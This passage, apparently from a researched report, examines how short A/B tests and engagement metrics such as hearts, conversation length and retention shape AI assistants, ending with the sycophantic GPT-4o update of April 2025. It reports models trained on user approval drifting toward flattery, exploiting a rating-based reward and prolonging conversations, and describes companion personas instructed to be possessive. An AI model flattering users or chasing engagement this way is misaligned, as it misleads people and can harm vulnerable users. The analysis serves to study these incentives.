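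### What companies found when they kept measuring

Several companies have kept a test or a holdout running long enough to compare early and late results.

| Company and change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added notification badges | DAU up 7% | DAU up 2.5% |
| YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied | More people watched at least one video a day | The effect grew over more than four months |
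| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
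| Bing made its search results worse on purpose | Sessions per user slightly up for three days | Sessions per user significantly down after almost two weeks |

For Pinterest's badges and YouTube's varied recommendations, a short test got the direction of the long-term effect right but its size wrong. In the other four cases, the direction changed over time. The evidence for some of these cases is weaker than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues took Facebook's two-year result and YouTube's recovery in watch time from books and don't fully describe either experiment.

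Facebook's ranking formula includes quality terms, which move some kinds of content up or down regardless of predicted clicks. The company removed many of these terms for a random group of users. The terms whose removal mattered most dealt with clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to display advertising. For a month the change looked like a success because the bad content held people's attention. Users' loss of interest eventually outweighed this, but only after far longer than any ordinary test runs.

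Bing's experiment is the best documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes how, in early 2011, Bing gave half of 2.2 million users an older, less accurate ranking system for 47 days. Almost every query had at least one different result in its top ten, though many kept the same top three. For the query "yahoo email", the page people wanted was not ranked first.

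The harm showed up first in what people did within a session. From the first day, users of the deliberately damaged search engine needed more queries per session, 3.66 against 3.57, and a smaller share of their queries succeeded. Sessions per user, which measures how often people came back, rose for three days and then declined, and the fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. The early rise was never significant, so the reversal is weaker than it looks. Still, a company that tested for one week and decided on sessions per user would have missed the harm.

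Even after 47 days, users of the worse system were active on an average of 4.500 days, only about a third of one percent fewer than the 4.515 days for other users. Song and colleagues found that people were using Bing less often, but found no sign that they were abandoning it altogether.

In an accidental version of the same experiment, a bug gave one group of Bing users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked better next to bad results. A less helpful assistant might also get more messages because users have to ask again.

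Advertising also has slow effects. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes ads blindness, in which people who see poor ads learn to ignore all ads. A short test of a page with more ads records the extra clicks but misses most of this learning. After measuring the effect, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, with good results for users and the business. At the music service Pandora, a test that ran for more than a year found that the effect of extra ads could more than double between two months and one year.

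### How often the direction changes

Most participants in the 2026 workshop did not think such reversals were a common problem. They thought published cases make reversals look more frequent than they are, because a reversal makes a better story than a stable result. Kohavi and colleagues looked through Bing's experiments in 2012 and could not find one in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Google has reported that a short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect.

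The participants said that when reversals do occur, they cluster in changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and experiments on prices. Content quality is the category that matters most for an AI assistant. Making an assistant more flattering, or more willing to guess than to admit ignorance, lowers the quality of its replies to get a better reaction, much as promoting clickbait does. Experts are thus least willing to trust a short test in the cases most like flattery.

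The evidence that reversals are rare also has gaps. Companies usually stop a test early if the change looks very good or very bad, so the tests that run for months are unrepresentative and include few obviously harmful changes. A test must also be large to establish that a small effect has reversed. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

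### Predicting the long run from the first weeks

Companies can't wait for long-run results, so they predict them using surrogates, which are short-term measurements that stand in for long-term outcomes. The simplest surrogate is the early value of the same metric, such as a change's effect on DAU in the first week, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. Workshop participants called this an autosurrogate and found it hard to beat.

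Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked whether two weeks of data could predict the longer-term results of 200 tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms. The tests compared 1,098 changed versions with controls. They fitted a formula that predicts a person's average daily outcome over 63 days from that person's first 14 daily values, applied it to everyone in a test, and compared the predictions for the changed and control groups. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time.

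That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, so part of what is being predicted is already known. The results for versions worth releasing are more informative. Of the versions the two-week prediction would have picked, 79% were also winners at 63 days. The prediction found 65% of all the 63-day winners, and it never picked a version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

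Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even though they miss a third of the winners. Moving from two-month to two-week tests could allow up to four times as many tests, and running about 53% more would make up for the missed winners. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones, that their effects add up and that extra tests cost little. Those conditions are plausible for a recommendation algorithm with many adjustable settings, and for small changes to an assistant's standing instructions. They are less plausible for newly trained models, since each candidate is expensive to produce.

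The argument also relies on winners being interchangeable, but in the worked example, a two-week test would tend to find versions like A and miss versions like B. Netflix's figures don't show how many of the missed winners had effects that grew slowly and how many had effects too small to detect in two weeks.

Other companies build surrogates from several early signals. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sets out two assumptions behind their predictions. Surrogacy means that the early signals carry all the information about the change's later effects, so two people with the same early signals have the same expected later outcomes whichever version they use. Comparability means that the link between early signals and later outcomes is the same in the new test as in the older data the company learned it from. Hartog and colleagues examined 196 experiments at the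 delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both assumptions.

Surrogacy fails most obviously when a change is permanent. Economists developed some of these methods for programmes such as job training, which end while their effects continue. A new version of an assistant is still answering questions in the fifth month, and the first week's data can't include what it does then. Huang and colleagues handle this by using the predicted signals for each period to predict the next. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced the error from bias by 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts.

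Comparability fails when a company starts trying to raise the surrogate itself. Suppose a company learns that people who send an assistant many messages in their first week are more likely to be active six months later, then tests a version that ends every reply with a follow-up question. Users send more messages, so the formula predicts more activity in six months. But in the older data, people probably sent many messages because they had a lot of work for the assistant, and a follow-up question doesn't give anyone more work. A workshop participant gave a similar example, which the group called "metric gaming". If past experiments showed that activity at day 7 predicts activity at day 60, a team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

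The older data can mislead even if nobody games them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that the median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes than for people with shorter sessions. The researchers note that this is a correlation, and keen users would produce it even if long sessions had no effect on when people return. When analysts checked observational forecasts of this kind against the results of Pandora's long advertising experiment, the forecasts were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

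A company can avoid much of this by learning its surrogate from earlier long experiments. Google's advertising team did this and developed a formula that uses short-term measures of ad quality to predict how users will change. Each data point came from a study of about three months, so even Google had very few. A formula learned from one kind of product change can also fail on another, and a new AI model may differ from its predecessors in ways no earlier experiment covered.

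Short tests also miss many occasional users. Someone who opens an assistant about once a month, at random times, has roughly a one-in-five chance of appearing in a one-week test. The results therefore lean towards heavy users, and a change that would turn occasional users into daily ones may have little effect on them.

### What a one-week test already selects for

If early and late effects on return visits usually agree, a company can select for long-run return without running long tests. Slingshot AI chose versions of its mental health chatbot by next-day retention in tests of about 48 hours. If next-day retention behaves like the metrics that Netflix and Bing studied, most of the versions it chose would also have had better retention months later. Any trait that brings people back, whether through usefulness, habit or attachment, can then accumulate over a series of very short tests, even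 if nobody at the company is considering long-term effects.

This holds only when the company bases its decision on return visits. The evidence compares a metric's early value with its later value, so it gives no reason to think that thumbs-up ratings in the first week predict who will still be using the assistant months later.

Short tests also favour faster routes to long-run return over slower ones. If all versions' effects build up with the same half-life, a one-week test ranks the versions correctly on average, because each has shown the same 15% of its eventual effect. The ranking is much noisier, though, which weakens selection. When effects build up at different speeds, the ranking goes wrong because the test favours a habit that forms within days over one that takes two months, and usefulness that people notice immediately over usefulness they discover when a difficult problem comes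 up.

It is unclear how fast such effects build up for AI assistants. The one-month half-life comes from content ranking on social networks, and the other results come mostly from feeds, search, video and advertising. The half-life might be longer for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, because it could become more valuable, or harder to leave, over many months. For simple questions it might be shorter than a search engine's, since people can try a rival in seconds.

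In nearly all of these experiments, "long-run" means business outcomes such as active users, watch time or revenue. Facebook's users were less active after two years without the quality terms, but that doesn't show whether they were less happy, or whether the people who stayed were those whom staying harmed most. Some platforms do survey users about their well-being, but Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure. A company that adds a well-being survey to a two-week test of an assistant should therefore expect no significant difference in most cases, including some in which the new version would do harm over a year.

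## What each metric rewards

Many of the user actions a company can count in a one-week A/B test happen within seconds of a reply, and an assistant can increase them in ways that have little to do with whether users come back. The table lists the common metrics from the shortest time horizon to the longest.

| Metric | When the company records it | Behaviour that tends to raise it |
|---|---|---|
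| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Just after a reply | Correct and clear answers, agreement, praise |
| Heart or other emoji | Just after a reply, often the last one | Warmth, encouragement, a friendly goodbye |
| Side-by-side win | After the user reads two replies | Looking better than the other reply, for instance by being longer or livelier |
| Conversation length | At the end of the session | Follow-up questions, role-play, fast replies, answers that fail the first time |
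| Next-day return | One day later | Unfinished tasks, a plan for tomorrow, few bad replies |
| Retention in days 8 to 14 | In the second week | Usefulness for recurring tasks, habit, attachment |
| DAU | Every day of the test | Anything that makes people open the assistant on more days |

Published experiments support most of the entries for hearts and conversation length. The entries for return visits are based more on reasoning, because few companies have published tests that link a specific assistant behaviour to retention.

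### Reactions to a single reply

When a company asks people to compare side-by-side replies, it picks whom to ask and when. Thumbs and emojis come only from the small and unusual sample of people who feel moved to leave one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied hearts on Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot, where only about 0.1% of replies receive one. Hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, and people often add one to end a conversation on a good note. Refusals get few hearts, even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

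Meta considered retention when it chose hearts. It wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to whether people stay. The team took users' reactions on their first day and checked whether the same people were active in days 8 to 14. It used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning) varied with those reactions, adjusting for how many prompts each person had sent on the first day and how often they had generated images.

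The last column below converts the odds ratios into retention, assuming that 40% of people would otherwise return.

| First-day signal, 10 percentage points higher | Odds ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 41.9% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 41.2% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 38.3% |

Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention, so Meta trained on hearts.

### How Meta trained a model to earn hearts

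Han and colleagues first built a scoring model that estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart. They adapted a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it on a million real conversations, a tenth of which had received a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the scoring model ranks the first higher about 85% of the time. It is poor at telling true replies from false ones, and they concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style.

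They then checked whether the score could predict live test results. They computed the average score of each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. Across the ten versions, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen when it A/B tested them. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would let a company discard weak candidates before any user saw them. Han and colleagues recommend using the score this way, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

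Next they trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model that differed only in how much the heart score counted. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
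| Baseline | 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies, against 100 for the baseline, a gain far too large to be chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with an estimated range from under 1% to almost 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although the same person often sends several.

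The heart-trained versions were bubblier and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were about as long as before. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and in one conversation it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28%. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. The share of such messages rose by about two percentage points, which would add about 2% to the number of hearts. The warmer tone probably produced most of the gain, and a tester would find it much harder to object to than a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye.

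Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question only about half as often as the baseline. Training on approval here made the chatbot quicker to wrap up. Selecting versions by conversation length would probably have had the opposite effect.

### Whether more hearts would bring people back

The odds ratios compare different people, but a company needs to know what happens when the same people get a more lovable assistant. Someone who sends hearts on the first day may enjoy chatting with software, and would then probably return whichever version Meta served. Another person may leave a heart and come back because the chatbot solved a problem, in which case a more cheerful tone would add nothing. Adjusting for the number of prompts and images removes some of the difference between heavy and light users, but not differences in temperament or purpose. The same problem arises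 with the Office subscribers who see more error messages and cancel less often.

The link is also very weak at the scale of real product changes. If the first-day heart ratio means hearts per reply, a rise of ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate, but the aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if the odds ratio described cause and effect, that increase would lift retention from 40% to about 40.005%. By the rule of thumb for sample size, a company would need about 1.4 billion users in each group to detect the difference.

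The true effect could be much larger than that. A 28% rise in hearts might reflect an improvement that most users noticed without tapping a heart. The effect could also be smaller, or negative, if the 16% drop in the helpfulness score drove people away. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, so comparing their retention in days 8 to 14 would have been the natural way to find out, but Han and colleagues report only the hearts.

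### Conversation length

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used people's behaviour as feedback. The chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model, which is weak by current standards. The study measured retention, which Meta's did not.

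Chai labelled replies automatically. Under one rule, a reply was good if the user kept talking after it, and under another, if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. The company trained scoring models on these labels. During chats, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

Chai's tests of conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session, ran for at least twelve hours. Adding a scoring model to the chatbot increased length by as much as 70%. Chai also ran a 30-day test on new users to compare three kinds of label.

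| What the scoring model predicts | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In Irvine and colleagues' tests, the version with the longest conversations gained the least retention, and a version that barely changed conversation length gained twice as much. These results don't fit well with their explanation that retention rose because conversations got longer. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the top two versions is uncertain, but choosing by conversation length would have lost more than half of the best version's gain in retention.

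Avoiding bad replies may do more to bring people back than prolonging a session. A test using Chai's star ratings gives some support to the idea that bad replies matter most, although it measured only conversation length. About 84% of ratings were already four stars, the maximum. Training the scoring model to pick out four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error, while training it to avoid one- and two-star replies lengthened them by 9.8%.

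Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When Chai delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Conversations can get longer for bad reasons too. Similarly, queries per user rose at Bing when a bug gave people very poor results and they had to search again.

### Return visits

A visit the next day may only mean that the user hadn't finished a task. By the second week most one-off tasks are over, so return depends more on recurring needs, habit or attachment. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, fitted a curve to the share of Chai's new users who were active k days after joining:

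R(k) = R(1) × k^β

Here R(1) is retention after one day, and β is a negative number that describes how fast users stop returning. Comparing two versions then requires the differences in both R(1) and β.

In an invented example, version A starts with retention 10% above the current version's and keeps that lead. Version B starts only 2% above, but its β is higher by 0.05. B passes A by day 5 and is 21% above the current version by day 30. A company that selects on next-day return would release A, while one that selects on retention in days 8 to 14 would release B.

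In 30-day tests, Chai compared several models with a blend that picked one of three models at random for each reply. The blend started with much better retention than Vicuna, one of its three components. Vicuna lost users more slowly, but Lu and colleagues say it would have needed an extended period to catch up. The blend also kept more users than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a far larger model.

Lu and colleagues write that retention may not match what they really care about. Their main objective was the average time each visiting user spends in the app, on the theory that good conversations hold people's attention for longer. That theory is reasonable for entertainment but poor for users who want a tax question answered.

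The newer published work on conversational characters and companions uses shorter tests. Slingshot AI chose versions of its mental health chatbot by next-day retention, and Meta's 2026 account of its Instagram and WhatsApp characters relies on seven-day tests of engagement.

### What OpenAI and xAI say they count

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial because researchers had previously cared about how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily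 or weekly had become an important measure.

In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company that chose versions by session length would be unlikely to add such reminders. On the same day, Turley announced that ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (quoted in Willison, 2025). The two announcements are compatible, since a person who opens ChatGPT for one minute a week counts as a weekly user.

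Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing employees who had access to the message, that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a more demanding target of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer, a technology newsletter, also reported the target and noted that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer while Google's Gemini was growing.

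DAU can rise by 5% without any new users. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week and open it on three days on average, which gives about 343 million daily users. If each weekly user opened it on one more day about every seven weeks, DAU would rise by 5%. A slightly stronger habit could produce that small change as easily as a better product.

*How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati) reports that usage used to surge with every big upgrade to the model, but that some staff later noticed users responding differently to improvements in its intelligence. If most users can no longer tell a smarter model from its predecessor, versions will differ in daily active users mainly because of other traits, such as personality, memory and prompts to continue.

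The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarises a report in The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence when OpenAI tuned its models, and that the company wanted people to log in daily instead of weekly or monthly. The summary connects this to ChatGPT's tendency to end replies with several follow-up suggestions. Anyone can see the suggestions, but the claim about the motive comes second-hand from unnamed employees. If the purpose was daily logins, Chai's results give some reason to doubt that the suggestions would achieve it, since the scoring model that did most to keep conversations going did least for retention.

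Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly tracked time directly. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot Grok, in meeting after meeting. They cite two unnamed people, and xAI did not respond to them. The claim is plausible because Musk's social network X was already publishing a similar figure, "user seconds", which Fortune (2024) called an odd metric that nobody else used.

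The reporters also obtained and verified the standing instructions for Grok's companion characters. One character was told to be possessive and extremely jealous, and another was told to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. The instructions are better evidence than the remarks about the metric that xAI wanted long sessions, but they don't show that the company chose between versions based on how long users spent in conversation.

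### Advertising as an incentive

A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so an extra message uses computing power without bringing in more money. An extra message from someone who sees ads can bring in revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2024 that ads somewhat misalign the incentives of users and the company serving them. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) cited the remark as ads arrived in ChatGPT.

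OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 for its free plan and for Go, its cheapest paid plan. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the company's principles, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and says that OpenAI puts user trust and experience above revenue. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced in February that the test had begun, keeps the heading "Long-term value" from that list but discusses the relevance of ads under it and omits the sentence about time spent. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the announcement also refers readers to the January principles.

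In March, about six weeks after the test began, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Six weeks is early to judge, given how slowly the effect of extra ads built up at Pandora. The ad business has grown quickly since then, and by the end of August it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

How much advertising rewards long sessions depends on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a place where people decide what to buy and where to go, which makes its advertising more like a search engine's than a social network's. A hotel wants to reach someone who is planning a trip, and gains little from that person's third hour of conversation about something else. OpenAI also said when its ad test began that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, so a long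 emotional conversation would earn nothing directly.

Return visits can increase advertising revenue. A person who turns to ChatGPT for every small decision will see more ads than one who uses it for occasional research. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it may well keep the advertising system separate from the model. But if it prefers versions with higher DAU, and higher DAU means more ads shown, the choice of version affects advertising revenue even when no advertiser influences an answer. Neither the January nor the February announcement explains whether revenue counts in the A/B tests of new models.

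The people who see the ads use ChatGPT mostly for personal matters. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that about three-quarters of requests on the free plan and 57.6% on Go are unrelated to work. Meta's training for hearts had its largest effect in personal conversations, so warmth may matter more to this audience than to office workers.

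According to Communicate, a trade magazine, OpenAI's internal order of priorities is user trust, user value, advertiser value, then revenue. The magazine also cites Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, among those who doubt that OpenAI will keep to such principles given the commercial incentives. Her doubt is reasonable, but advertising strengthens an incentive that competition for users had already created. The October 2025 target shows that OpenAI was pursuing daily active users before it sold any ads, and later that year it delayed work on ads to concentrate on ChatGPT itself.

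### Approval as a stand-in for return

Even a company that cares only about whether users return has practical reasons to train on approval. Users give a heart to a specific reply, so training can make similar replies more likely. A return visit in the second week follows from dozens of replies and from whatever else happened in the person's life, and nobody can tell which reply to credit. Han and colleagues found that their method of predicting live results worked for several signals besides hearts, but they warn that retention is much harder to model because it is so long-term. Irvine and colleagues describe 30-day retention as expensive to measure, since the company must keep the same people on the same chatbot for the whole month.

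Companies therefore often optimise immediate approval as a stand-in for later return, but the two may be only loosely linked. Meta's score had a correlation of 0.95 with hearts across versions of its chatbot, but the team compared hearts with retention only across users. If the correlation between hearts and retention across versions were 0.3, the correlation between the score and retention could be anywhere from about zero to 0.58. The score is certain to be positively correlated with retention only if the correlation between hearts and retention is above 0.31.

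Han and colleagues propose that future work optimise directly for long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust. Training on retention would avoid relying on hearts as an uncertain predictor of whether users return, but it would reward habit and attachment as well as usefulness.

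## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced the version in ChatGPT several times over the next year. In April 2025 it released a version that test users had preferred and returned to more often, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Outsiders probably know more about this launch than about any other change to an AI assistant, because OpenAI published two accounts of it and its employees described the test results to the New York Times.

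### Earlier versions and users' choices

OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' choices well before the April update. *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a Decoder article drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their queries and trained updates on the answers they picked. These choices show only users' immediate reactions, which can favour flattery.

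The method may also encourage flattery because users judge replies to their own prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results from this. Someone who has just described their business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good, unlike a stranger comparing the same two replies.

OpenAI could tell that users preferred a version of its model without being able to explain why. In August 2024 it announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update that users "tend to prefer", judging by experiments and feedback. The company said it would have liked to describe exactly how the replies differed, but measuring such differences was still a research problem. Sources at OpenAI told VentureBeat that the company had based the update on user feedback. OpenAI kept this chat version separate from the one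 it recommended to most developers so it could adapt the chat version to chat users' tastes.

OpenAI entered the August version on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site since renamed LM Arena, as "anonymous-chatbot". It took first place after more than 11,000 votes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). The November version also reached first place, after about 8,000 votes, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases updated GPT-4o model that reclaims the No.1 spot* (2024). Its creative writing score rose from 1365 to 1402. A 37-point lead on the site's scale means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

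The November version did worse on tests with right answers. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024) reports measurements by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Between the August and November releases, the score fell from 51% to 39% on GPQA, which has hard science questions, and from 78% to 69% on MATH, which has competition problems. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's rank for mathematics on the Arena rose from fourth to third.

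Training on user choices may not have caused the lower scores. The new model generated text more than twice as fast, and Artificial Analysis concluded that it was probably smaller. The two comparisons may also start from different versions, since OpenAI kept separate models for chat and for developers. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* gives the November version 129 on a combined index of capability, against 128 for the original GPT-4o, so little had changed in six months by that measure. Whether test scores fell or barely changed, Arena voters were not rewarding better ones.

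Later versions fit this pattern less well. In January 2025 OpenAI reported higher scores on GPQA and MATH, along with "a bit more enthusiastic" use of emojis. In March it reported cleaner code and better instruction-following. Training on users' choices evidently did not stop the model from becoming more capable.

According to The Decoder, people at OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025. The published evidence shows only that usage grew while GPT-4o was available. Over the same months, OpenAI also added a more natural voice mode, a shared editor for writing and code, and scheduled tasks, which can bring people back every day. A/B tests of each model version could separate the model's effect from the effects of these features, but OpenAI has not published their results.

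If GPT-4o did raise daily active users, then immediate approval and return visits both already favored it before April. Arena votes record only an immediate preference, but the ranking mattered to OpenAI. Altman wrote in a late 2025 memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", according to Journal reporting cited in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. The memo came months after the April update, so it shows only that OpenAI still valued the leaderboard in late 2025.

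### How training came to favour flattery

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They wanted to improve its science, coding and less measurable traits such as intuition, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Another change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

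OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified calculation shows how changes that look harmless individually could do this. Suppose that a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary signal but 0.3 higher on the thumbs signal. The total reward for flattery is then

net reward = 0.3 × w_thumbs − 0.2 × w_primary

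where each w is the weight that training gives to a signal. All the figures below are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

| Training recipe | w_primary | w_thumbs | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 1.0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Thumbs signal added | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Other changes weaken the primary signal | 0.7 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.01 |

An engineer who tested either change separately would find that training still discouraged flattery, but the two changes together encourage it. The advantage for flattery is tiny, but reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly, so a model can drift a long way towards a behaviour that scores only slightly higher.

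Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, suggests that OpenAI trained a scoring model to predict thumbs ratings and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. When training uses several rewards, he argues, the model improves fastest on whichever is easiest to raise. Agreeing with people is easier than solving hard problems for them. His account is an informed guess, but it fits OpenAI's description of the update.

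Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices record a user's immediate reaction, but an assistant's memory of that user grows over weeks. The April update also changed when the model saved memories, and such a change might have its full effect only after a test has ended. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Lambert adds that memory is hard to test offline, because engineers would have to invent users with realistic histories.

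### Choosing HH

OpenAI kept the few candidate versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's account doesn't specify which usage patterns the A/B test measured. According to employees, the results included whether users came back, and HH did better on that. The test therefore measured behaviour at least a day further ahead than the reward signals used in training did.

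The earlier screening would not have removed a flattering candidate, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A candidate could do well in mathematics and safety however much it praised users. The finalists could therefore differ in how much they flattered people, and user reactions then helped decide which one OpenAI released.

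It's unclear how much of HH's lead came from flattery. The same update was meant to improve problem-solving in science and mathematics, and OpenAI described it as more proactive in guiding conversations. Any of these changes could make people prefer or return to it. In the experiment on sycophantic chatbots described earlier, participants, if anything, liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. An A/B test that averages over all conversations would then favour it, despite the harm to people who brought it their doubts and grievances.

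### The warning and the launch

Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before launch. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't enter it as a formal finding. OpenAI does acknowledge earlier internal discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o. The difference between the accounts matters because a company has less excuse for overriding a specific warning about flattery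 than a general sense of unease.

By the time OpenAI had to decide, it had four kinds of evidence about HH's behaviour.

| Evidence | Result for HH | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None, since no live user takes part |
| Users' ratings and choices | Favourable | The reply just read |
| Return visits | Favourable | At least a day |
| Expert testers | Some felt that something was wrong | A conversation, plus their judgement of where it might lead |

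OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update, HH, because of subjective impressions alone, despite its good evaluations and test results. It launched HH, citing positive signals from users who had tried it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Expert judgement conflicted with user data at the launch, and the experts were right. They spent little time with the model, but they could consider whether constant validation would be good for someone, which ratings and return visits don't measure. They also noticed that HH tended to prolong conversations, which an analyst looking only at usage figures might have counted in its favour.

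OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected users to find the changes subtle and didn't announce them in advance. Altman posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the release with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and cites the lack of sycophancy tests as a sign that the release was premature.

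### Complaints and withdrawal

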